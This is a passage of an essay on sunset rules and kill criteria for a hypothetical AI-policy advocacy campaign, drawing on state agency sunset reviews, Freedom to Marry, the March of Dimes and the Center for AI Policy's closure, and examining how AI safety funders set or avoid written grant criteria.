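The founders eventually closed for a different reason, after rereading earlier studies and finding that similar programs had increased contraceptive use with little effect on pregnancies. Of the four such studies their essay describes, two found no change in pregnancy rates, one found a reduction of less than 1 percent, and one found a 19 percent relative reduction in the risk of closely spaced births. The likely explanation is that many women in the pilot were breastfeeding and abstaining from sex, so they were already unlikely to become pregnant. The founders concluded that even a 10-point rise would have been far too small to make the program worth expanding.

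The founders of the Maternal Health Initiative provisionally decided to close it before Christmas 2023, reconsidered separately over the holiday, and made the decision final at the end of January 2024. Closing was easier for them than it would be for many groups, because they had only three employees and their donors and advisers supported the decision. They also considered switching to another program. Eustis-Guthrie mentions New Incentives, a charity that switched from cash payments meant to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their children to payments for vaccinating children, and now has more than 3,000 employees. The founders saw no comparable opening, and neither wanted to lead a new program alone. They gave their remaining money to other organizations.

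If they had promised to continue whenever the pilot reached the threshold, the phone survey might have led them to continue when they should have stopped. They had measured whether women took up contraception, but the doubt was about whether that affected pregnancies.

The AI campaign could make the same mistake. If two committees approve its bill by May 2028, the kill criterion won't stop the campaign, even if a later step in the theory of change fails because published frameworks don't make developers more careful. California allows an earlier check, because by December 2027 developers there will have had more than two years to respond to SB 53. The outside reader proposed for the campaign state's frameworks in 2030 could start with California's in December 2027 and report whether any developer has delayed or changed a model because of one. If none has, the board should ask whether another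 state needs the same law, even if the committees are about to approve it.

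## Sunset rules

A sunset rule requires a board to decide, on a set date, whether its project is still needed. For the campaign, that date is June 30, 2029. Without a sunset rule, a board can put off the question for years, because a kill criterion forces a decision only if somebody thought of the right condition beforehand.

A sunset rule depends only on a date, so it needs no measurement and leaves less to argue about than a rule that depends on, say, whether a committee has really approved a bill. The campaign closes on that date unless the people who want to continue make their case and win a vote. If the board splits evenly or doesn't meet, the campaign closes. The drawback is that a campaign a week from winning expires by default, just as one that never got a hearing does.

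People use "sunset" for three different arrangements. The first, which the campaign uses, is expiry with possible renewal. The second is a fixed end, where a project closes on its date whatever happens, as when a placement program pays someone's salary in a legislative office for only one year. The third is closing on success, where a project has no end date and closes when it reaches its goal.

### What happened to agencies with expiry dates

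US state governments have the longest record of expiry with renewal, having set expiry dates for their agencies since 1976. *Sunset in Texas* (Sunset Advisory Commission, 2025) describes the process in that state. Before an agency's expiry date, a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews the agency, starting with whether the state still needs it. The agency then expires on that date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for 12 years. An agency that expires has up to a year to wind down.

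Most agencies survive sunset review. The counts below come from the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States* (2015), and the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

| State and period | Reviews | Bodies or laws ended |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, since 1977 | 603 | 42 outright, and 54 whose work moved elsewhere |
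| Texas, 2006–2013 | 79 | 14 |
| Ohio, 2005–2010 | 274 | 79 |
| Nine other states, 2007–2014 | 152 | 11 |
| South Carolina, 20 years to 1998 | 117 | 2 |

Ohio's figure is high because the state reviews many small boards and temporary committees. The long-run Texas count includes repeat reviews of the same agencies and reviews of some bodies that the process can't abolish, so the share of agencies that eventually closed could be higher than the share of reviews that ended in closure.

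Reviews in Texas cost about $28.6 million over the 27 years to 2009, or roughly $1 million a year. A Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite estimated that they saved $27 for each dollar spent, while the Texas commission's own figure is $17 since 1985. Such figures depend heavily on estimates of what would have happened without the reviews. The commission expects its 2025 reviews to save a net $135 million over five years, but its staff attribute $147 million to a single change in how quickly prisoners enter rehabilitation programs. South Carolina's legislature dropped its own review program in 1998 because it concluded that the program cost far more than it saved. Its auditors had recommended 15 closures, but the state made only two minor ones.

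Closures also seem to come mostly in the early years of sunset laws. Figures in Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* imply that states ended 271 bodies in the first six years and only about 54 more by January 1989, though the two totals come from different surveys. Cicero Institute's *New Research* calls this pattern "Cleaning House". The institute favors such laws and employs the author of the study it describes, which estimates that agency sunsets raise economic output per person by 27 to 60 percent. That effect is implausibly large for a law about reviewing state boards. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* acknowledges that the average effect is meaningfully smaller when poorly matched states are excluded.

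Sunset reviews may do more good by making agencies answer questions than by closing them. Waller, in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, found that states with sunset programs spent less, apparently because legislators supervised officials more closely and not because agencies closed. However, a simpler comparison in the same work found no significant difference in spending. Baugus and Bose quote a Texas senator who said that legislators had little chance of getting answers from an agency unless it needed their votes to survive. Similarly, a grantee has more reason to answer a foundation's awkward questions in the month before renewal than at any other time.

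A sunset rule only works if the agency believes it could close. In 2009 the renewal bill for the Texas transportation department failed, and legislators held a special session to keep it open, according to the Texas Comptroller. No state can do without road maintenance. In 2025 the legislature did let the Texas Lottery Commission expire, but moved the lottery itself to another department. A four-person campaign has no such protection, so its expiry date is a more serious threat.

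### Freedom to Marry closes

Freedom to Marry launched in 2003 with a single goal, same-sex marriage throughout the United States. According to its own history, its published strategy was to win enough states and public support for the Supreme Court or Congress to settle the matter nationally. The Court did so in June 2015, and the organization began to close.

It is less clear how firmly Freedom to Marry had decided in advance to close. Its founder, Evan Wolfson, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015) that the plan had been to shut down once it won. HuffPost's *Freedom To Marry Shares Lessons From Victorious Equality Campaign* reports that he had said the same in an earlier interview, apparently some months before the ruling. But WFDD's *After Supreme Court Decision, What's Next for Gay Rights Groups?* describes closing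 as the tentative plan "for months". All three accounts rely on Wolfson's word rather than a document from 2003.

In January 2015 Wolfson promised employees at least three months' pay after the ruling, with time to look for other jobs. The organization planned to give its leftover money to partner groups and its records to Yale. Some of the staff joined Freedom for All Americans, a new anti-discrimination nonprofit that began in the same New York office. This kept their experience in use, but the new nonprofit had to attract supporters for its own goal under its own name.

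A promise to close on success doesn't cover failure. If the Court had ruled the other way, Freedom to Marry could have continued indefinitely without breaking its promise. The AI campaign needs an expiry date as well as a promise to close if it succeeds.

### The polio foundation finds another disease

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. By the 1950s it had 3,100 local chapters and raised tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly in small donations. It became the standard example of goal replacement, in which an organization achieves its goal and adopts another. David Sills of Columbia University studied its volunteers in his 1957 book, *The Volunteers*. According to Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation faced the question of what would happen to its volunteers' energy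 and devotion once the job was done.

The foundation had no rule for closing, but it prepared carefully to continue. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that its president, Basil O'Connor, foresaw the problem in 1951, when Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine, and hired Melvin Glasser to plan for it. In 1954, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, the foundation commissioned surveys of the public and its own volunteers. Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new program.

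These criteria mostly tested whether a cause suited the foundation. One essential criterion was that the health problem threaten people in every region and class, which would help attract small donations. Glasser considered the health of old people a huge concern, but the foundation's leaders rejected it, partly because they thought it wouldn't interest the chapters and offered no clear path for research. O'Connor thought that closing such a capable organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

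In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would take on arthritis, birth defects and other viral diseases as well as polio. But donations, which had been falling since the vaccine succeeded, kept falling until 1965, the year after the foundation dropped its arthritis work and concentrated on birth defects. By 1959, chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients.

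The Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* argues that managers should disband an organization once it has fulfilled its mission. The later history of the foundation now called the March of Dimes makes this hard to accept as a universal rule. The March of Dimes says it campaigned for rubella immunization and helped reduce a class of birth defects by promoting folic acid. This is its own account, and nobody knows what its donors would otherwise have supported. But it did useful work that an automatic closure in 1955 might have prevented.

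A better rule would let an organization propose a new goal but make it argue for that goal from scratch. Some states do this with new regulatory boards. In what Baugus and Bose call a sunrise review, people who want a new board must first justify it, including with a cost-benefit analysis. If the AI campaign wins its law and the staff want to work on enforcement, the foundation should judge their proposal against those from other groups, giving them credit for their experience but not for needing new jobs.

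### Staff, routine renewals and patient opponents

A known end date gives good staff a reason to leave early. If the campaign's director takes another job in February 2029, the nonprofit loses its best-connected person in the middle of its last session. Freedom to Marry's promise of pay is a sensible remedy, but its staff were also in demand elsewhere, so one can't tell from its experience how much the promise helped. At the campaign's current spending rate, three more months would cost up to $150,000. Separating the decision to close from the closure itself, as Texas does, also gives people time to hand over their work.

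Routine renewal is a more serious objection, since most reviewed agencies survive. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and supporters can resist change more easily. A popular director could probably do the same with a friendly board. The nonprofit can make renewal harder by requiring more than a simple majority and an estimate from someone outside the organization. It can also limit how long each renewal lasts. In its 2007 session, the Texas legislature extended one agency for only two years so that the Sunset Advisory Commission could keep examining it, according to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007).

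Renewal also gives people a chance to make new demands. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have expanded government through bills the legislature must pass. If a coalition needs every member's consent to renew, each member could demand that it take up a new cause in return. The members could avoid this by agreeing at the start that they may renew it only for its original purpose.

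Opponents may wait for the campaign to end. A committee chair who knows that it runs out of money in June 2029 could promise it a hearing in 2030. There seems to be little evidence on how often this happens. The nonprofit could keep the date in its sealed record, or tell legislators truthfully that the board can renew the campaign. Freedom to Marry's opponents couldn't use this tactic, because only a victory would have ended the organization. The AI campaign can't adopt the same rule without giving up its protection against continuing forever.

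### Time limits in AI policy

A fixed-term grant is the most common time limit in AI policy, but it works as a sunset rule only if neither side assumes renewal. If the program officer has already told the director to expect another three years, renewal at the end date is just a formality.

Clear examples of AI organizations with expiry dates are hard to find. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has supported AI safety work since 2017, is closing. *Closing the LTFF* explains that few other funders were making grants in the field when the fund started, but others have since set up. That is a good reason to close, and the first question in a Texas review is designed to uncover it. If the fund had been due to expire every three years, its managers would have had to ask that question in 2020 and 2023. They might well have answered that the field still needed the fund.

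Coalitions more often set deadlines for others than for themselves. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. Over 200 people backed it, including Nobel Prize winners and former heads of state, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. The deadline is for governments, so it isn't a sunset rule for the campaign. The organizers could add one by announcing that the coalition will dissolve in March 2027 unless its members sign up again, which would show how many of them still think the approach can work.

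A group might instead tie its lifespan to a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive and plan to spend everything before then, but such forecasts change. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. One of its forecasters moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A group that had promised to close on that date would have lost more than a year of its planned life, though a later revision might have restored some of it.

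Tying the end date to a forecast brings back the arguments that a sunset rule is supposed to avoid, because people can disagree about whose forecast to use. A simpler rule would set a calendar date using today's forecast and have the board review it if a named forecast changes substantially. If the timeline shortens, the board could then decide whether to close sooner or spend faster.

### A renewal test for the campaign

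The campaign's sunset rule doesn't yet specify how the board should decide. A fuller version might read:

> The campaign ends on June 30, 2029. It may continue for one more year only if four of the five board members vote that month for a written proposal. The proposal must explain why the state still needs the law and include an outside adviser's estimate of the chance that it passes in 2030. An abstention counts as a vote to close. If the campaign closes, staff will receive pay until September 30.

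Suppose both committees approved the bill in 2028, so the campaign did not trigger its kill criterion, but the 2029 session ended without a law. If another year still costs $600,000 and the foundation still values the law at $6 million, renewal makes sense only if the chance of passing it in 2030 is above 10 percent.

The adviser might estimate a 50 percent chance that both committees approve the bill again, a 40 percent chance that both chambers then pass it, and a 75 percent chance that the governor signs it. Multiplying these gives a 15 percent chance of a law, worth $900,000, so the board should renew. If the technology committee has a new, hostile chair, the chance of committee approval might be only 20 percent. The chance of a law would then be 6 percent, worth $360,000, and the board should close the campaign.

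The question of need could reverse the first answer. If the outside reader has found that California's frameworks changed little, or that a second state's law would add little to them, the foundation might now value the law at $3 million. A 15 percent chance would then be worth only $450,000. Even if the staff have worked well and still have good prospects of winning, the money could do more elsewhere.

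Often the adviser can only put the chance between 6 and 15 percent. The calculation can't settle the decision in that case, so the default applies and the campaign closes unless four board members are convinced it should continue.

If the governor signs the law before the deadline, the campaign should still close on June 30. The only task that has to happen after that is the outside reading of the state's first frameworks in 2030. The foundation should hold the $20,000 to pay the reader, since the nonprofit may no longer exist by then.

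## How AI governance funders have used or avoided written criteria

The foundation behind the hypothetical campaign is unusual in requiring a threshold before the session opens, an outsider to check the votes, and a good reason to continue its funding. The organizations that fund most real AI governance work do some of this, but mostly in private. In 2025, an advocate whose group had just closed for lack of money accused these funders of having no formal criteria.

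Funders can write criteria for choosing projects, for judging afterwards whether they succeeded, and for deciding when to stop funding them. A funder may have one kind without the others. For example, it could score applications against a detailed guide but never check what its grantees did, or choose projects by instinct but set an exact stopping rule for each. The public dispute has mostly been about choosing projects, though both sides often argue as if it were about all three.

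### What the main funders publish

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder of AI safety, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Open Philanthropy's earlier *Request for proposals* listed the criteria staff would use to assess AI governance applications: whether the theory of change justified the planned activities, the applicant's track record and strategic judgment, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness, and whether the project was the right size for the program. Staff weighed these "holistically", so applicants couldn't tell how much each one counted.

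According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, that call closed on January 25, 2026, and the funder is moving staff toward finding gaps in the field themselves. It expects to open more calls but hasn't decided when. The shift may lead to better grants, but it also gives groups seeking funding less to read about what the funder is looking for.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $50 million in 2025. Its website lists questions it asks about a project. Longview also promises donors quantitative predictions about the key outcomes of each grant it recommends, with the probability of each outcome. These predictions sound a lot like milestones, but Longview doesn't seem to have published a record of how they turned out.

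The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, chose projects by score. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average was above a cutoff, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. A project that averaged 2.7 would have been funded under the old cutoff but not the new one. The cutoff was therefore a way to ration money, and it didn't define what a funded project had to achieve.

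The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It asks several recommenders to estimate how valuable it would be to give each applicant each additional amount of money, and an algorithm turns their estimates into proposed grants. This is more quantitative than most grantmaking, but each recommender decides what makes a project valuable.

Smaller funders also differ in how they assess proposals. ARM Fund, which grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, lists a clear theory of change and a track record among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*, but it will still support a promising project whose case is vague. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF grant program in 2025* describes a process in which the best applicants see reviewers' comments and can revise their proposals before the final decision.

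| Funder | Choosing projects | Judging them afterwards | Ending them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Six criteria, weighed holistically, in a call that has closed | Staff forecasts, with overall scores published in 2022 | Staff can make later payments depend on milestones |
| Longview | A list of questions | Predictions given to donors | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | An average score above a cutoff | – | – |
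| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders' estimates of the value of additional money | – | – |

A dash means that no written criterion seems to be public. The funder may still have agreed on one privately with a grantee.

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, written after two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team, Hazell (2026) mentions that a grantmaker can make the second half of a grant conditional on the grantee hitting certain milestones. This is a kill criterion for the grant if the funder really withholds the money when the grantee misses them. Hazell doesn't say how often funders use this option or have withheld a payment.

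### Grants with a purpose but no criterion

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, explains its grants in more detail than most funders. In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), it gives the purpose of each of five grants worth about $1.16 million in total. One provides $200,000 to Apart Research, a research nonprofit, for a six-month project to test whether AI models manipulate people. The EU AI Office was to use the results before its new enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

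This is close to a success criterion because it has a date and a named user. It lacks only an observable result, such as the office adopting at least one of Apart's measures by August 2. Another grant gives $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to help defend the UK's AI safety institutions while they are politically vulnerable. A criterion for that grant would be harder to write because the institutions might survive without help. The grant pays for polling and press work, so the think tank could at least state beforehand which ministers or parties it hoped to influence and what they would do differently.

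Founders Pledge may have agreed on such details with its grantees. If it published one line on the expected result of each grant, donors could check the next report against this one.

Coefficient also tends to explain its record through examples. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists successes including Cybench, which evaluators use to test AI models' hacking abilities before release, and Epoch AI, whose data newspapers and the UK government have cited. These look like good grants, but the article is meant to attract donors and doesn't include how many similar grants achieved little. Coefficient also claims, without showing the calculation, that it can typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants its main funder makes. It does admit one strategic mistake, that staff were slow to recognize the growing value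 of technical safety research.

### The forecasts that one funder scored

The best public evidence about a funder's own predictions is still Open Philanthropy's June 2022 review. Staff had made 2,850 forecasts about grants and scored 743 of them, and the scored forecasts were fairly well calibrated overall.

Good calibration doesn't mean that the staff could tell which grants would do well. Someone who gives every grant a 50 percent chance will be perfectly calibrated if half of them succeed, but this is no help in choosing between them. Forecasters call the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones resolution. When half of all events happen, a Brier score equals

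0.25 − resolution + calibration error.

Prieto gives a resolution of 0.037, out of a maximum of 0.25. The overall score of 0.217 implies a calibration error of only about 0.004. When Prieto grouped the forecasts by confidence, the share that came true in a typical group was about 19 percentage points (the square root of 0.037) above or below the overall average. This is useful, but much weaker than a funder would like when choosing between two campaigns.

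Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto wasn't sure spending longer on them would be worthwhile. Nearly half covered two years or less, and only 13 percent covered four years or more. They also came from every cause the organization funds, including farm animal welfare and vaccine trials. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of whether its staff can predict the results of slow political campaigns.

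It is also unclear how much the forecasts affect the funder's decisions. The forecasting section of the internal grant write-up was optional. One sample forecast gave an 80 percent chance that staff would want to renew the grant, which could come true simply because they liked the grantee. When a reader asked how forecasts influenced decisions, a staff member was unsure and guessed that they were one piece of evidence among several.

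### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its most ambitious proposal would have required licenses for advanced AI and testing by independent auditors. Over two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and ran eight briefings. Three offices accepted its proposed edits to draft bills.

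In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), appealed to the public for money. He wrote that CAIP had failed to get funding from traditional donors and would have to shut down unless it found more within 30 days. CAIP had stopped operating by June, although Green-Lowe planned to keep the corporation and website and was willing to return if funding appeared.

Green-Lowe then published a long critique of the funders. He says they never told him how many bills CAIP should have been able to edit for $2 million, how many meetings it should have held, or how much press coverage it should have won, and never suggested better measures. He says that if he had known their expectations in 2023, he might have refused the work as impossible on that budget, or concentrated on what they wanted.

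Green-Lowe has an obvious stake, since he lost his organization because of these funders' decisions and wants them to move money from research to advocacy. But he published the emails from Open Philanthropy and Longview, so readers don't have to rely on his summary. He also sent the five largest institutional funders a draft a week before publication. Several people offered corrections, which he says didn't affect his main point.

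| Funder | What it told CAIP |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CAIP's policy thinking was good, but there were doubts about its "political aptitudes", and its lobbying record was not strong enough |
| Longview | CAIP was doing good work, but there were more promising projects than its donors could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A standard rejection in March 2024, with no feedback because of the number of applications |
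| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anonymous comments, including that other policy groups were better, and one round of follow-up questions |
| Macroscopic Ventures | It had consulted its advisers and decided against a grant |

Open Philanthropy's email was more informative than Green-Lowe acknowledges. It explained that the bar for 501(c)(4) groups was especially high because money for them is scarce, and that CAIP's strengths were in work that an ordinary charity could do. An applicant could act on this by moving its policy research into a charity and raising its lobbying money from other sources. The comment about political aptitudes was much less useful because CAIP couldn't tell from it what it should have done differently. The funder could have named an observable result, such as persuading a senior member of the relevant committee to introduce a bill that CAIP had drafted.

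A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund later objected more specifically, telling Green-Lowe that CAIP was publicly blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity. The manager worried that CAIP would give up clarity for influence. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which CAIP had discussed extinction openly, and says he got no direct answer. A written criterion for judging a group's public statements might at least have settled which articles counted.

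### Other explanations for the rejections

One of CAIP's founders left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the organization began. Some readers of the appeal suspected that the founder's reputation had brought in the early money and that funding stopped because the founder left. Green-Lowe agreed that funders gave the departure far too much weight. None of the funders seems to have confirmed this publicly.

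A former CAIP employee was more critical, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs, lacked technical expertise and never settled on a clear direction. Several people who knew the funders told the employee that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. Nobody the employee spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good. When asked whether CAIP's work had made a difference, the employee said, "we don't really know".

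Another reader argued that an outsider can't judge a lobbying group because the most important facts are private, such as whether it has offended legislators or taken up time they would have given to a better group. This reader trusted the funders because they could see CAIP's case and still declined to fund it. Green-Lowe called the reader's examples excellent criteria and said he would probably have accepted the decision if a funder had told him CAIP was failing one of them. This seems to be the strongest point in his favor, because a funder that knows a group is annoying congressional staff can help by saying so, even if it has no scoring guide.

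CAIP's numbers are difficult to judge without something to compare them with. If it spent $2 million, each meeting cost about $4,900, and each of the three accepted edits cost almost $670,000 if nothing else it did had any value. A funder with twenty policy groups in its portfolio could say whether that is normal, but one applicant can't. (CAIP could still have proposed its own criteria. It wrote a plan of its policy priorities each year, and could have added dates, probabilities and a condition for closing.)

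One donor did tell Green-Lowe that it compared groups by estimating how much good their laws would do and how close those laws had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought this should have favored CAIP, whose laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. If a strict law is ten times as valuable as a mild one, raising the strict law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point does as much good as raising the mild law's chance by 10 points. But it is very hard to tell whether a small group has raised the chance of a strict federal law by 1 point or by a tenth of a point. If it was a tenth, the group backing the mild law does ten times as much good. The donor may have calculated badly, but its method doesn't necessarily favor ambitious groups.

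Funders turned CAIP down when choosing what to fund, and none ended a grant because CAIP had missed a target. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP several times before, and the money ran out when nobody provided more. This resembles a sunset rule without an agreed test for renewal. An agreement in 2023 on what would justify a second grant could have helped the funder and would have given CAIP's staff more than 30 days to prepare for closure.

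### Would a scoring guide help?

When Green-Lowe asked about formal criteria, the same manager wrongly replied that no functional fund in the world has them. Green-Lowe used to help score applications for homelessness services at HomeBase, which ran annual competitions in about 30 counties with a written scoring guide. A program could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and HomeBase published the results. Federal law required this procedure.

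Scoring suits homelessness services because a program learns within months how many people it has housed. A funder can award points for this year's results and use those points both to judge the old grant and to choose the new one. A campaign for a federal law may have no comparable result for five years. A funder could still award points for things it can see early, such as staff who have worked for a legislature or sponsors from both parties, but these would only help it choose projects, not show whether they succeeded.

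Written criteria can also be bad. Green-Lowe cites Ability Central, a disability funder whose scoring guide awards five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project is needed. He disagrees with this weighting, but points out that he could object only because the funder had written it down. That is a good argument for publishing criteria, but Green-Lowe offers no comparison showing that funders with scoring guides choose better projects.

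He attributes the informality partly to inexperience. Judging by their online profiles, none of the AI safety grant evaluators he found had done similar work at a conventional foundation. He may have missed people, and experience with rubrics for rural schools might not transfer to lobbying. But an AI safety funder could find out at little cost by hiring one evaluator from a conventional foundation.

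### Reasons for staying informal

Time is the most practical reason. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world evaluate and recommend AI safety grants, and expected them to direct over $1 billion that year. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund rejected, or left waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. (Hazell was trying to recruit grantmakers, which is a reason to emphasize the shortage.)

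If 50 people direct $1 billion, each is responsible for $20 million, or about 33 grants the size of the campaign's yearly $600,000. Spending half a day on criteria for each grant would take a little over three working weeks a year. That is a substantial amount of time, but far less than it would take to write detailed feedback for every rejected applicant. The shortage of grantmakers is therefore a good reason to keep rejection letters short, but a weaker reason to fund projects without written criteria.

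Green-Lowe replies that funders could hire more people. He estimates that Open Philanthropy gave over $100 million a year for AI governance. If it spent 11 to 15 percent of that on administration, as he says foundations usually do, a twentieth of the administrative budget would be $550,000 to $750,000, enough for a couple of specialists in grant criteria. On these figures, money isn't an obstacle, but Hazell says that experienced people who understand AI safety and can manage others are hard to find, and that organizations are cautious about giving newcomers control of large sums. A specialist in criteria wouldn't need all of those skills, so Green-Lowe's suggestion is more realistic than hiring another grantmaker.

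Some funders also practice hits-based giving, accepting many failures in return for a few very large successes. Hazell's example is a program for training AI safety researchers, now called MATS, that received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. It began as a students' side project with five fellows in its first cohort, and a demanding first-year target might have ended it. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with about 100 fellows.

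This is a reason to set lenient kill criteria for new projects, but it doesn't justify having no success criteria. A funder that estimates a 10 percent chance of major success for each of 40 independent grants should expect about four major successes. If its estimates are right, the chance of getting none is 1.5 percent (0.9<sup>40</sup>), so getting none would be strong evidence that the funder was too optimistic. But the funder can only test this if it wrote down beforehand what would count as a major success.

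*we need unhobbled donors* argues that large funders are reasonably good at giving more money to proven organizations but can struggle with new ones, which need quick decisions and a high tolerance for failure. If so, a small donor could fund a new group for one year with a single milestone and leave the detailed criteria to the next funder.

Confidentiality is a better reason for keeping criteria private than for not writing them. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. An official may also tell a funder that a group is unhelpful, which the funder can't repeat without exposing the source. But funders can keep a sealed record of their criteria, or show each grantee only its own. Written criteria are still needed when a funder and a grantee trust each other, because they can remember a conversation differently after eighteen months.

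The Long-Term Future Fund had another reason to avoid written criteria, as it deliberately employed managers with different principles. Green-Lowe suggests that each manager could publish their own criteria. The manager he asked said their thoughts were scattered across many online comments and would be a pain to collect. Collecting them would be even harder for applicants, especially as they didn't know who would read their application.

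Some grantmakers also fear that applicants would game written targets. That is a real danger when the target is a number of meetings, but a much smaller one when it is a recorded vote.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can measure what ultimately matters. Another manager at the fund suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. The manager has since concluded that such estimates are too difficult and that funders mostly have to rely on their best qualitative judgment.

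Green-Lowe thinks funders should try to make a rough estimate. If they can't get within a factor of ten, he argues, they should stop choosing between individual projects and fund every plausible one in the best category, which he thinks is advocacy. This doesn't follow, because if a funder can't estimate the value of a single lobbying group, it is hard to see how it could know that lobbying is the most valuable category. The funder may still be able to tell a competent group from one that will antagonize the offices it lobbies.

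Micro-dooms might help a funder choose projects by exposing large disagreements between its staff, but the funder can't use them to judge a project afterwards, because nobody will ever observe that the risk fell by 0.01 points. To judge a project, the funder needs an outcome it can observe, such as a committee vote on a bill.

### What donors say they can't tell

Jack Lewars, who sells monitoring advice, reports that Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, found that 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All 22 earn to give, meaning they take well-paid jobs partly to donate. The 13 included four of the six donors who work at leading AI companies.

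The 59 percent figure comes from only 22 donors. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 39 to 77 percent. The figure for AI company employees is even less certain, since one person changing their answer would move it by 17 points. The finding is also about individual donors, many of whom have little time to investigate, rather than professional grantmakers.

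Future Matters has a stake in this subject because it coordinates about 130 organizations in AI policy and biosecurity and, according to Founders Pledge, received $301,600 for that work in 2026. It says the donors are uncertain because AI governance work is hard for outsiders to see. Lewars thinks donors are also to blame because they don't ask the right questions before they give.

Both explanations may be partly right. Most of the 13 donors don't seem to know whether their grantees did what they promised. Written criteria would let donors check that, but not whether a law made anyone safer.

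### Can a foundation make a bill's passage a condition?

US tax law restricts what a private foundation can write into a grant agreement. Section 4945 of the tax code imposes a 20 percent tax on money a foundation spends on lobbying, including grants it earmarks for lobbying. An earmark is a written or spoken agreement that the grantee will use the money for a particular purpose. If the campaign's agreement committed this year's $600,000 to getting the bill passed, the foundation could owe $120,000, and far more if it didn't try to recover the grant.

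A foundation can still support charities that lobby. It may give general support and let the charity decide how to spend the money. It may also fund a specific project, as long as the grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget.

Under a formula that many charities can choose, a charity that spends $600,000 a year may spend up to $115,000 of it on lobbying (20 percent of the first $500,000 and 15 percent of the rest). A campaign that exists to pass one bill would probably exceed this limit and need a sister 501(c)(4) for most of the lobbying. Private foundations can't pay for that part, but individuals who don't claim a tax deduction can, which is one reason their money is so valuable to advocates.

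These rules restrict what a foundation may pay for. Its staff may still predict that a bill will pass, or check the legislature's record before making another grant. The nonprofit's board can also adopt a signed law as its own success criterion. Making payments depend on legislative votes, as the campaign's revised kill criterion does, is riskier because the tax authorities might treat that as an agreement to lobby for those votes. A lawyer should review such a clause before anyone signs it.

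The foundation could keep most of the benefit by making one-year grants for general support. The board would adopt the kill criterion itself, and the retired clerk would report the committee votes to the board. Each June the foundation would decide whether to make another grant, and it could consult the clerk's public findings. The foundation would have promised nothing about votes, but funding would still end unless it approved more.

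Groups that work on executive policy have more freedom, because these tax rules define lobbying as attempts to influence legislation. A foundation can generally set milestones such as a federal agency including a certain safety test in its final rule, or a president signing a certain executive order.

### More money and faster decisions

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It also says it now makes decisions faster. These totals don't show how much went to policy work.

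In an interview for Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger predicted that AI wealth would soon add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traces the figure to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold roughly $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10 percent of that a year would come to $37 billion.

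The estimate depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public, and on what their shares are worth. Berger's organization also expects to handle some of the money. Most of the money will probably go to other causes, such as health, but even 1 percent for AI governance would be $370 million a year, more than three times the $100 million that Green-Lowe attributed to Open Philanthropy.

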